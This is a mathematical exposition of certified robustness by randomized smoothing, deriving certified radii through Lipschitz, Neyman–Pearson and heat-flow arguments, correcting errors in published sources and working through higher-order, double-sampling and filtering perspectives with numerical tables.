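Multiplying Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by σ gives a function that has Lipschitz constant 1 and is easier to picture. For a half-space, σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is the signed distance from x to the boundary. For any other base classifier, it is the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the same smoothed score. Moving the input by r changes this equivalent distance by at most r. Salman and colleagues use this version to extend their result to general σ, but the integral they print for it lacks a factor of 1/σ, so the printed function rises to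 σ instead of 1 and isn't a cumulative distribution function.

### From the second lemma to the radius

With two classes, the derivation takes three steps.

1. At x, the winning class has the transformed score Φ⁻¹(pA), which is positive because pA > ½.
2. By the second lemma, its transformed score at x + δ is at least Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ.
3. The class still wins if that number is positive, since Φ⁻¹ is positive exactly when the score exceeds one half. This holds whenever ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

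The certified radius is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), the equivalent distance to a flat boundary. This matches the formula of Cohen and colleagues because Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA).

With more classes, a rival can overtake the winner before the winner's score drops to one half, so both scores matter. At x + δ, the transformed score of the winner is at least Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ. No rival starts above pB, so every rival's transformed score is at most Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ. The winner is still ahead if

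2‖δ‖₂/σ < Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB),

and multiplying by σ/2 gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues, who had proved it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about optimal statistical tests.

The argument also works with any increasing function m in place of Φ⁻¹, provided that m(p_c(x)) has Lipschitz constant L for every class c. Then (m(pA) − m(pB))/(2L) is a certified radius, as *Lecture 14* also notes. Choosing m(p) = p gives the radius from the first lemma.

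Given the limit on the slope, Φ⁻¹ is the best choice of m. A score that falls from 0.99 to 0.5 as fast as the limit allows falls slowly at first, then faster as it approaches one half. Choosing m(p) = p assumes that the score falls at the maximum rate throughout, which underestimates the distance. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ is inversely proportional to the steepest slope allowed at each value, so the change in Φ⁻¹ is proportional to the shortest distance over which the score can fall.

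### How much the second lemma gains

Here are the radii that each version gives for σ = 0.5 and two classes, so that pB = 1 − pA:

| pA | First lemma | First lemma, sharpened | Second lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.251 | 0.501 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.307 | 0.614 | 1.163 |

Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas give the same guarantee when the gap pA − pB is small, which is true only with the sharpened constant. At pA = 0.6, the first lemma then gives a radius of 0.125 and the second gives 0.127. With the constant they print, the second lemma gives about twice the radius of the first at pA = 0.6, and the ratio tends to 2 as the gap closes.

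Even with that constant, it holds only if both scores are close to one half. With 1,000 classes, a class could win with a smoothed score of 0.02 against 0.01 for the runner-up. For σ = 0.5, the sharpened first lemma then gives a radius of about 0.006, and the second gives about 0.068, about eleven times as large. A score of 0.01 is close to the minimum of 0, so it can't rise quickly, just as a score of 0.99 can't fall quickly.

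The gap can never exceed 1, so the first lemma never certifies a radius above 0.63σ, and its sharpened form never certifies one above 1.25σ, however confident the smoothed classifier is. The second lemma has no such limit. As the top class's probability approaches 1, the steepest slope the lemma allows shrinks so quickly that the certified radius grows without bound.

In *Lecture 14*, Jerry Li describes the bounds from before 2019 as essentially of the first kind. That understates the Rényi bound of 2018, which also grows without limit with two classes. At pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 it gives a radius of about 0.95, more than either form of the first lemma could certify at that noise level.

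### Checking the units

Checking units is a quick way to confirm where σ belongs in these formulas. A score is a pure number and the input moves through a distance, so the score's slope has units of 1/distance. The noise level σ is also a distance, so any Lipschitz constant for a smoothed score must be a pure number divided by σ, and any certified radius must be a pure number times σ. The same applies after Φ⁻¹ is applied to the score, because the result is still a pure number.

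*Lecture 14* contains a slip that this check catches. Jerry Li's version of the second lemma gives the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) as σ instead of 1/σ. Combined with his own general argument, it would lead to the radius

R = (1/(2σ))(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

whereas the theorem that he sets out to prove correctly has σ/2 in front. The two agree at σ = 1, the only value for which he writes the proof out in full. At σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the wrong version gives 2.56 instead of 0.64. For a half-space with that smoothed score, the prediction already changes at 0.64.

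The wrong formula gives different distances in different units, even though the classifier and the image are the same. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 changes σ from 0.5 to 127.5. The correct radius changes from 0.641 to 163 brightness levels, which is the same distance. The wrong formula gives 2.56 on the old scale, which equals about 650 levels, but 0.01 levels on the new scale.

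The slip comes from an inverted rescaling. To reduce the general case to σ = 1, the proof defines the new base score as f(z/σ) instead of f(σz). Smoothing f(z/σ) at noise level 1 corresponds to smoothing f at noise level 1/σ, for which a Lipschitz constant of σ is correct. With f(σz), the smoothed score at noise level 1 is p(σz), so p has Lipschitz constant 1/σ.

The notes also give the radius from the first lemma as (pA − pB)/(σ√2), with σ wrongly in the denominator. The two lemmas that the notes combine there are correct and give σ√(π/8) · (pA − pB).

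The slip in the second lemma has since spread. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* takes three lemmas from Jerry Li's notes, including the one with the constant σ. Its own theorem concerns a network with noise added at several layers, with noise levels σ₁ to σ_L, and gives the radius

R = (1/(2σ₁)) · (1 + σ₂²) · … · (1 + σ_L²) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

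With a single noise layer, this reduces to the wrong formula, although the same paper quotes the correct one two paragraphs earlier. The experiments use noise levels between 0.2 and 0.4. Having σ₁ in the denominator makes the radius 25 times too large at 0.2 and about 6 times too large at 0.4.

The remaining factors are a separate mistake. They come from assuming that smoothing a layer with noise level σ divides its Lipschitz constant by 1 + σ². But averaging a linear layer over Gaussian noise returns the same layer, so its Lipschitz constant doesn't change and the radius can't grow. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's evaluation of its method, which uses accuracy under attack and similar measures that don't depend on the radius.

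### The same inequality in the theory of heat flow

Mathematicians already knew the second lemma, stated in terms of heat flow. Let P_t f be f after heat has flowed for time t, which is the same as smoothing f with σ² = 2t, and let I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) be the function that limits the slope in the second lemma.

Mathematicians call I the Gaussian isoperimetric function because I(p) is also the smallest boundary size possible for a region with probability p under a standard Gaussian, when each piece of boundary is weighted by the Gaussian density there. A half-space attains this minimum. Bouyrie (2017), in *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator*, traces the result to independent proofs in the mid-1970s by Borell and by Sudakov and Tsirelson.

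Among regions of the same probability, a half-space has the steepest smoothed score even though it has the least boundary. When the input moves, the smoothed score gains probability across some parts of the region's boundary and loses it across others. For an interval, gains at one end offset losses at the other. A half-space's boundary all faces the same way, so there is no such offset.

In 1996 Bakry and Ledoux proved an inequality that limits the gradient from above by the same function I. Bouyrie calls it the reverse isoperimetric inequality. In flat space, for any f with values between 0 and 1, it is

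I(P_t f)² − (P_t I(f))² ≥ 2t · |∇P_t f|².

Bakry, Gentil and Ledoux (2012), in *On Harnack Inequalities and Optimal Transportation*, reprove the inequality and derive a Lipschitz bound from it. Dropping the second term on the left preserves the inequality, and dividing by 2t and taking square roots then gives |∇P_t f| ≤ I(P_t f)/√(2t). Hence Φ⁻¹(P_t f) has Lipschitz constant 1/√(2t), which is 1/σ. (Their σ(t) equals 2t in flat space, so it is the variance σ² here.) Bouyrie states the same bound.

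The proof needs neither Stein's lemma nor a rearrangement. Let f_s = P_(t−s) f be the temperature after time t − s, and consider A(s) = P_s(I(f_s)), which means letting heat flow for time t − s, applying I, and then letting it flow for the remaining time s. As s goes from 0 to t, A(s) goes from I(P_t f) to P_t(I(f)), the two quantities in the inequality. The function I satisfies I·I″ = −1, and together with the heat equation this gives

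−(d/ds) A(s)² = 2 · P_s(I(f_s)) · P_s(|∇f_s|²/I(f_s)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at least 2(P_s|∇f_s|)². The gradient commutes with the heat flow in flat space, so P_s|∇f_s| is at least |∇P_t f|. Integrating 2|∇P_t f|² from s = 0 to s = t gives the factor 2t.

The theory also contains weaker limits on the gradient, and each of them yields a certificate too. Bouyrie gives the reverse Poincaré inequality, which in the notation of smoothing is σ²‖∇p‖₂² ≤ W_σ(f²) − p². For a score between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most p(1 − p). Bakry and colleagues give a reverse logarithmic Sobolev inequality, from which one can derive the limit σ‖∇p‖₂ ≤ p√(2 log(1/p)). Turning each limit into a radius for two classes, as with the second lemma, gives the following values at σ = 0.5:

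| Inequality | Limit on σ‖∇p‖₂ | pA = 0.6 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Poincaré | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.101 | 0.464 | 0.685 |
| Reverse logarithmic Sobolev | p√(2 log(1/p)) | 0.088 | 0.484 | 0.929 |
| Reverse isoperimetric | φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) | 0.127 | 0.641 | 1.163 |

These radii are calculated from the inequalities, since neither paper deals with classifiers. In the logarithmic row, p is the runner-up's score. The Poincaré radius can't exceed 1.57σ, while the logarithmic one grows without limit as pA approaches 1. The isoperimetric inequality gives the largest radius in every column because a half-space attains the inequality's bound at every value of p.

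The 2019 papers thus mainly added the application to classifiers. Cohen and colleagues derived the certified radius by a different method. Salman and colleagues, who cite none of the work on heat flow, showed that the radius follows from the smoothness of each score separately, using little beyond calculus.

For soft scores, the older inequality is stronger than their lemma because it includes the term P_t I(f). This term is zero for a hard score, since I(0) = I(1) = 0. If the base score is instead ½ at every input, the smoothed score is constant and its slope is zero. The full inequality gives this result because the two terms on its left cancel, while the second lemma still allows a slope of 0.40/σ. The extra term's value at x alone would not be enough to enlarge a certified radius, because the certificate has to limit the slope at every point between x and x + δ.

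## What one smoothed score proves, and what further information adds

Many base classifiers have the same smoothed scores at x but behave differently elsewhere. A certified radius based on those scores has to hold for all of them, so it can be no larger than the radius of the least stable one. With two classes, the least stable one is a half-space, since no base classifier with the same winning score at x loses its majority after a shorter move. The smoothness argument reaches the half-space through the slope of the transform at each point. Cohen and colleagues reached it by comparing x directly with x + δ, which makes it easier to use further facts about the classifier.

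### The Neyman–Pearson proof

Suppose there are two classes and a fixed perturbation δ. Let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. The base classifier returns the winning class A on X with probability pA, and we want the lowest probability with which it could return A on Y.

Moving the input changes the weight of each point u in the average. The density of Y at u divided by the density of X at u is

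ρ(u) = exp(δ·(u − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far u lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. With a single input variable, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, a point 1 behind x keeps 8 percent of its weight, while the weight of a point 1 ahead of x is multiplied by 4.5.

The worst base classifier returns A at the points that lose the most weight. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this choice as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed size as cheaply as possible. The size of the bag is pA, and ρ(u) is the price per unit of space at u. One takes the cheapest points first and stops when the bag is full. Since the price rises steadily in the direction of δ, the points taken form the half-space

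δ·(u − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖₂ Φ⁻¹(pA).

To confirm that nothing is worse, let h be the score of this half-space, f any other base score with the same average at x, and t the value of ρ on the boundary. Then

E[f(Y)] − E[h(Y)] = E[(f(X) − h(X))(ρ(X) − t)] ≥ 0.

As in the Lipschitz proof, the two factors never have opposite signs.

At x + δ, the half-space has smoothed score Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same radius as before.

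Both proofs use the same rearrangement, but the Lipschitz proof ranks noisy copies by v·z and the Neyman–Pearson proof ranks them by ρ. For a very short δ, ρ − 1 is approximately δ·z/σ², which is the weight in Stein's lemma. The Lipschitz proof therefore applies the Neyman–Pearson argument to infinitely small moves and adds up the results. This would normally give a looser bound than treating the whole move at once, because a different classifier could be the worst one at each point along the path. Here the same half-space is the worst at every point, so the two bounds are equally tight.

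*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the result in terms of the equivalent distance to a flat boundary, which changes by at most r when the input moves by r.

With more classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the argument twice, to find the winner's lowest possible score at x + δ and the runner-up's highest. The two worst cases are half-spaces facing opposite ways. They don't overlap if pA + pB ≤ 1, so a single classifier can contain both, provided there are enough other classes to fill the gap between them without any scoring above pB. The winner loses its lead in this classifier as soon as ‖δ‖₂ exceeds R, so no larger radius is valid.

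Such a classifier exists for every direction of δ, so the perturbations that can be proved harmless from the two scores form exactly a ball. But the worst-case classifier is different for each direction, and the real base classifier can be at most one of them.

### A half-space and an interval

A tight formula in this sense can still underestimate the radius of a particular classifier. At σ = 0.5, the two simple shapes with exact smoothed scores give the following results:

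| Base classifier and input | Smoothed score | Certified radius | Distance at which the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space, boundary 1 away | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Interval [−1, 1], input at the centre | 0.954 | 0.845 | about 1.000 |

For the half-space, the certificate is exact, as Cohen and colleagues prove for every linear two-class classifier at every noise level.

The interval also has its nearest boundary at distance 1, but there is a second boundary on the other side. Noise can carry a copy across either one, so the score is lower. The formula gives 0.845, the distance at which a single boundary would account for all of the lost votes. But when the input moves towards one boundary, it moves away from the other, and the votes it regains there partly offset those it loses.

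Both situations give the same smoothed score, 0.954, but their slopes differ. The slope is zero at the centre of the interval, whereas a half-space would give a slope of about 0.19 there.

### Adding the gradient

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) add the gradient as a second constraint. They look for the lowest score class A could have at x + δ among all base classifiers that match both the smoothed score and its gradient at x. They solve this problem with a generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma.

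The shortest dangerous move goes straight against the gradient. For that direction, the worst base classifier returns A on a slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries. Let w₁ and w₂ be the positions of the boundaries ahead of and behind x, measured along the move in units of σ. Three equations determine the radius R = σr:

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = pA,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇p(x)‖₂,

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½.

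The first two fit the slab to the measured score and gradient, and the third finds the point where the slab loses its majority. (The published version of the second equation has its left-hand terms the other way round, which would describe a move towards higher scores.)

For the centre of the interval, the first two equations give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2. This slab is the interval itself, so the certificate is exact and the radius rises from 0.845 to about 1.000. At the other extreme, the gradient is as steep as the score allows. The boundary behind x then moves off to infinity, the slab becomes a half-space, and the radius is the one from the score alone. Solving the equations for σ = 0.5 gives these radii:

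| pA | Steepest possible gradient | Half as steep | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.194 | 0.340 |
| 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.822 |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 1.214 | 1.288 |

If the smoothed score is known to be flat at x, a larger radius can be certified than from pA alone, particularly when the winning class has only a narrow majority. The gain shrinks as pA approaches 1.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, Mohapatra and colleagues found only marginal improvements in the Euclidean radius, which they attribute to the existing radii already being nearly optimal. Since the table allows for larger gains, the small improvements also suggest that their upper limits on the gradient were usually close to the largest possible value. Smoothed networks may really be that steep, or the limits may have been loose.

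Estimation error certainly contributes. Mohapatra and colleagues say that estimating the whole gradient takes 10 billion noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. (At the steepest possible slope, 10 billion copies would reduce the random error to about 0.1 percent of the gradient's length, so they presumably chose the figure to cover much flatter scores.) The radius requires only the gradient's length, which takes fewer copies to estimate. They split the sample in two, estimate the gradient from each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The random errors in the halves are independent, so they largely cancel.

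With 200,000 copies, the number used for CIFAR-10, the calculated upper bound on the slope of a completely flat score is still about 0.021/σ at 99.9 percent confidence. This is a small part of the maximum slope of 0.175/σ when pA = 0.9. When pA = 0.99, the maximum is only 0.027/σ, so most of the possible gain is lost.

The gradient helps much more against restricted perturbations. A steep gradient nearly identifies the base classifier, although it does not increase the Euclidean radius. At the steepest possible slope, the base classifier must be a half-space, and any perturbation that stays on the input's side of the boundary is provably harmless, however long. If the gradient of such a classifier is spread evenly over the three colour channels of an image, a perturbation confined to the red channel has to be √3 times as long as the ordinary radius to reach the boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues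 report significant improvements for red-channel perturbations and for perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute changes. Uniform noise still gives larger radii than Gaussian noise when length is measured this second way, but it does poorly on Euclidean length.

### Variance and Lipschitz constants

In 2026 the same idea reached regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify that a smoothed prediction moves by less than a chosen tolerance ε. Besides the gradient, with length G, they use the variance C of the base network's output over the noise. The largest possible shift at distance R is

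√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G,

and the certified radius is the largest R that keeps this below ε. Without the gradient, the radius has the closed form σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)). The worst-case function is then no longer a step but is proportional to the ratio ρ, apart from a constant. Adding the gradient gives it a linear part as well. On a task of predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, Zhang and Frank report significantly larger radii than the previous best method.

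These formulas don't improve on the classifier certificate when applied directly to a hard score. At σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the tolerance is 0.4. The variance alone gives a radius of 0.51, and knowing that the gradient is zero raises it to 0.60, which is still below the 0.64 from the smoothed score alone. The formulas allow outputs of any size, whereas a score must lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and Frank therefore treat outputs with a known range as a separate problem, with the range and the mean as additional constraints.

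One can also restrict the base classifier itself. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) assumes that its soft scores have a known Lipschitz constant L. A score then cannot jump from 1 to 0, so the worst case is a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L. The smoothed ramp is less steep than a smoothed half-space.

The gain depends on the ramp's width relative to the noise. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the values in Delattre and colleagues' illustration, the steepest slope at a score of one half falls from 3.32 to 2.81, so radii for scores close to one half grow by about 18 percent. At σ = 0.5 and the same L, they grow by only 1 percent, because the noise already blurs a jump far more than the ramp does.

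L is hard to find. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise at σ = 0.5, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a guaranteed upper limit of about 10 billion, which is too large to be useful. Searching for the steepest nearby change gives 19, but this isn't a guaranteed limit because the search can miss the steepest place. Delattre and colleagues therefore present their larger radii as approximations. The accuracy computed from these radii is closer to the network's accuracy under attack, which supports the view that the gap between certificates and attacks is partly due to ignoring the network's smoothness. For a LiResNet, a type of network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the guaranteed limit is 6 and the search finds 4.8. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the radius would grow by about 8 percent for scores near one half.

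### A second noise distribution

Averaging the base classifier over a different noise distribution at the same input also gives more information about it. At σ = 0.5, the interval from the earlier example scores 0.954 at its centre, the same as a half-space with its boundary 0.845 away. At σ = 0.4, the half-space would score 0.983, but the interval scores 0.988. A second measurement precise enough to distinguish these two scores rules out the half-space, which is the worst case behind the ordinary radius. In terms of heat flow, the second measurement is the temperature at the same place at an earlier time.

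*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a certificate. The method estimates the winning class's score under the original noise distribution P and under an additional one, Q. It then finds the lowest score the class could have at x + δ under P, given both numbers. In the knapsack picture, the bag now has two limits to meet. The worst-case region consists of the points u where the density of P centred at x + δ is less than λ₁ times the density of P centred at x, plus λ₂ times the density of Q centred at x. A numerical search finds the λ₁ and λ₂ that match the two scores.

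In principle, one extra distribution is enough for an exact two-class certificate. Suppose Q produces noisy copies throughout the region where the base classifier returns A, and nowhere else. The score under Q is then 1, so any classifier with the same scores under P and Q must return A on that whole region. The region already accounts for the whole score under P, so the classifier cannot return A anywhere else and must match the base classifier. However, constructing such a Q would require knowing the region in advance.

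Their main theorem covers a more realistic choice and gives a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d, whereas the ordinary formula doesn't involve d. At σ = 0.5, the bound is 3.9 for a 224 by 224 colour image and 0.55 for CIFAR-10.

The theorem has two requirements. One is a different kind of noise, the generalized Gaussian, with density proportional to

‖z‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ′²)),

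where σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)) keeps the average squared length the same as for ordinary Gaussian noise. The number k must be slightly below d/2. Ordinary Gaussian noise in high dimension has almost the same length every time: on ImageNet, its squared length typically varies by 0.4 percent. With the generalized noise that Li and colleagues use there, which has d/2 − k = 4, it varies by 50 percent. Many noisy copies therefore land much closer to the image. Li and colleagues also prove that with ordinary Gaussian noise, their assumption about the classifier would not be enough for a radius proportional to √d, whatever the certification method. The smoothed score is still a convolution, but with this noise it is no longer a Weierstrass transform.

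The other requirement is that the base classifier be correct at essentially every point within a distance T of x. T is the length that ordinary Gaussian noise stays below with some fixed probability, such as one half, so it is close to σ√d. Taken literally, the requirement is implausible, because at σ = 0.5 a ball of radius σ√d around a mid-grey picture contains every possible image, and the classifier would have to give almost all of them the same label. It can still nearly hold for noisy copies of x, because recognizable images of other classes make up a negligible share of the ball. The certificate doesn't depend on this requirement, since it uses the measured score under Q.

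That measured score limits the gain in practice. Even if all 50,000 copies drawn from Q receive the right class, we can conclude only that the true score is at least 0.99985, at the confidence level Li and colleagues use. The certificate must therefore allow for the remaining 0.015 percent being wrong in the most harmful places. In their simulations, this allowance quickly suppresses the growth with √d, although double sampling still gives larger radii than the ordinary method.

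Their experiments compare the two certificates on the same classifiers, with the same generalized Gaussian noise and 100,000 noisy copies in total. For classifiers trained on noisy images in the usual way, certified accuracy changes as follows:

| Dataset | Radius | From one score | From two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.0 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 18.9% | 20.6% |
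| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

The gains are consistent across training methods, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods gives similar or slightly higher certified accuracy. They think better training could improve their results, since existing methods suit the ordinary certificate. On an ImageNet model trained for ordinary Gaussian noise but smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the radii. A 2024 follow-up, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, extends the method to noise whose density falls off with a power of its length other than the square.

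*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each input. The usual proof needs the same σ at every input, but the paper shows that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method therefore computes one radius within which σ is guaranteed to stay the same and another within which the prediction is, and the smaller of the two is the certified radius. Its advantage is that it can use weak noise for one image and strong noise for another, though it doesn't extract more information from a given smoothed score.

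### Recovering the whole classifier

Every additional derivative at x rules out more base classifiers. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at x together leave only one possible smoothed score, because its power series around any point converges to it everywhere. Knowing them all would therefore determine exactly where the winner's score stays above one half, and the known limits on certificates that use the score alone would no longer apply. But the number of derivatives grows very quickly with their order, and a smoothed score for CIFAR-10 images already has 4.7 million different second derivatives.

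The smoothed scores at all inputs together also determine the base score, except on a set of zero volume. Smoothing multiplies a wave of frequency ω in the base score by exp(−σ²ω²/2), where ω is 2π divided by the distance in input space over which the wave repeats. This factor is never zero, so multiplying by exp(σ²ω²/2) undoes it.

In practice the smoothed score is only an estimate, and inversion multiplies its errors too. From 100,000 noisy copies, a score near one half has a standard error of about 0.0016. At σ = 0.5, an error of that size in a single wave grows as follows:

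| Period | Inversion factor | Error after inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 139 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 590,000 |

A base score lies between 0 and 1, so the error at period 1 is already serious, and the result at period 0.5 is useless. More samples hardly help, since reducing the error at period 0.5 to 0.01 would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ noisy copies. At period 0.25, errors are multiplied by about 2 × 10³⁴, so rounding in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic would ruin the result even with an exact formula for the smoothed score.

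A certificate depends on the smoothed score near x, so it doesn't require inverting the transform. The waves that are hardest to recover have the least effect on that score.

Nevertheless, the private learning method of Dufraiche and colleagues is based on inversion. They choose a loss function and look for another function whose transform equals it, rather than trying to recover an unknown function from noisy measurements of its transform.

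The learner wants to minimize a loss ℓ(x) but has only the noisy release x̃ = x + z, and ℓ(x̃) equals W_σ ℓ(x) on average. If g is a function with W_σ g = ℓ, then g(x̃) equals ℓ(x) on average, so the bias disappears. For sufficiently smooth losses, the function g is given by the series for the transform with alternating signs:

g = ℓ − (σ²/2)Δℓ + (σ⁴/8)Δ²ℓ − …

The conditions are that, for some constant a, the loss grows no faster than a multiple of exp(a‖x‖₂²), and the value at a point after applying the Laplacian k times grows no faster than (4a)^k·k! as k increases. The series then gives the inverse for σ² < 1/(4a), which is half the limit for the forward series. Hard scores don't meet these conditions, just as they don't meet those for the forward series.

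For two common losses of a linear classifier with weights θ and labels y = ±1, the series adds up to a simple correction:

| Loss | Correction |
|---|---|
| ½(y θ·x − 1)² | subtract σ²‖θ‖₂²/2 |
| exp(−y θ·x) | multiply by exp(−σ²‖θ‖₂²/2) |

The Laplacian of the squared loss is the constant ‖θ‖₂², so the series stops after one correction. Unlike a wave, the exponential loss grows when smoothed, so inverting the transform makes it smaller. Neither correction involves an estimated quantity, so the inversion has no measurement error to amplify.

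The correction raises the variance of training, because each corrected loss is right only on average over the noise. For the exponential loss, the bound on this variance can grow exponentially with the noise level. The noise is also much stronger than in randomized smoothing: in experiments on survey data about income and health insurance, the privacy formula implies a σ at least 4.8 times the length of the longest feature vector. Ordinary training on the noisy data produced the wrong model. With the inverse transform, averaging the fitted models over repeated draws of the noise gave a model that matched the loss of the best model on the original data, while individual models remained slightly worse.

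## The smoothed classifier as the output of a low-pass filter

The factor exp(−σ²ω²/2), which makes the transform so hard to invert, also describes how smoothing changes a score. Engineers treat a convolution as a linear filter, which multiplies each frequency in a function by a fixed factor. That factor, as a function of frequency, is the filter's transfer function. A low-pass filter weakens high frequencies more than low ones. *Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) describes a Gaussian-smoothed function as the output of a linear filter whose weights form a Gaussian pulse.

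### The frequency of a score

The simplest wave on input space is cos(ω·x), where ω is a vector with one entry for each input coordinate. The wave varies only along the direction of ω, with period 2π/‖ω‖₂. A high frequency here means that a class's score changes quickly as the whole image changes. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) studies a different kind of frequency, which describes how fine the patterns within one image are.

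To find the transfer function, smooth a single wave. By the addition formula for cosines,

E[cos(ω·(x + z))] = cos(ω·x) E[cos(ω·z)] − sin(ω·x) E[sin(ω·z)].

The last expectation is zero because the noise is symmetric, so the wave keeps its shape and position and only its height changes, by the factor E[cos(ω·z)]. Since ω·z is a Gaussian number with standard deviation s = σ‖ω‖₂, write the factor as c(s) = E[cos(sg)] with g standard normal. Stein's lemma gives

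c′(s) = −E[g sin(sg)] = −s E[cos(sg)] = −s c(s).

The only solution with c(0) = 1 is exp(−s²/2), so the transfer function is

H(ω) = exp(−σ²‖ω‖₂²/2).

Probabilists call this transfer function the characteristic function of the noise. The two are also equal for other additive noise, provided it is symmetric.

At σ = 0.5, a wave of period 4 keeps 73 percent of its height, one of period 2 keeps 29 percent, and one of period 1 keeps 0.7 percent. The fraction kept falls gradually as the period shortens, reaching one half at a period of about 5.3σ and one percent at about 2.1σ. Doubling σ raises each fraction to the fourth power.

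Other scores are combinations of waves, and smoothing acts on each wave separately. (A score doesn't fade away at infinity, so the general theory needs generalized functions, but the multiplication rule is the same.) Take a hard score that is 1 on [−1, 1] and repeats with period 4. It equals

½ + (2/π)[cos(πx/2) − (1/3)cos(3πx/2) + (1/5)cos(5πx/2) − …].

The jumps come from the infinite series of waves of increasing frequency. At σ = 0.5 and x = 0, smoothing leaves 0.5 + 0.4677 − 0.0132 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.9545, and the remaining terms are negligible. This matches the score of 0.954 at the centre of the single interval [−1, 1], because the nearest repeated interval is six standard deviations away.

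### The low-pass argument

The filtering picture suggests a short argument for why smoothing makes classifiers robust:

1. Adversarial examples exploit rapid changes of the score between nearby inputs.
2. Smoothing is a low-pass filter, so it removes rapid changes.
3. Therefore the smoothed classifier is robust.

For a suitable score the argument works very well. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the score of A at a number x is

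½ + 0.3cos(πx/4) + 0.2cos(4πx).

The slow wave has period 8 and the ripple has period 0.5. Without the ripple, the label would change only at x = 2 and x = 6 in each period of 8. The ripple replaces each of these boundaries with a cluster of seven, and the cluster around x = 2 runs from x ≈ 1.21 to x ≈ 2.57. For instance, the base classifier returns B at x = 1.25, in an interval less than 0.1 wide with A on both sides.

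Smoothing at σ = 0.5 reduces the slow wave's height only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.278, but reduces the ripple's from 0.2 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The only remaining boundaries are within a few billionths of 2 and 6. The pocket at 1.25 is now classified as A, with a smoothed score of 0.654 and a certified radius of 0.20.

Now take the score ½ + ½cos(2πx). The base classifier returns A around every whole number and B around the points halfway between, with boundaries a distance of 0.25 from each peak. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 gives

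½ + 0.0036cos(2πx).

Smoothing almost eliminates the score's rapid changes, reducing its steepest slope from 3.14 to 0.023. But the smoothed score exceeds one half exactly where the base score does, so the two classifiers assign the same label to every input and have the same adversarial examples.

The certified radius, meanwhile, has almost vanished. At a peak the smoothed score is 0.5036, and the formula gives R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.5036) ≈ 0.0045, against a true distance of 0.25. The same calculation for other periods, still at σ = 0.5, gives:

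| Period | Smoothed score at a peak | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.963 | 0.893 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.557 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.187 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.0045 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.125 |

The true distance is always a quarter of the period, with or without smoothing. The certificate can't guarantee this distance, because a half-space with its boundary 0.0045 away would have the same score. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures this kind of shortfall by comparing a certificate with the perfect one for the same smoothed classifier. For the wave of period 1, the score at a distance of 0.1 from a peak is 0.503, but the certificate guarantees only 0.424.

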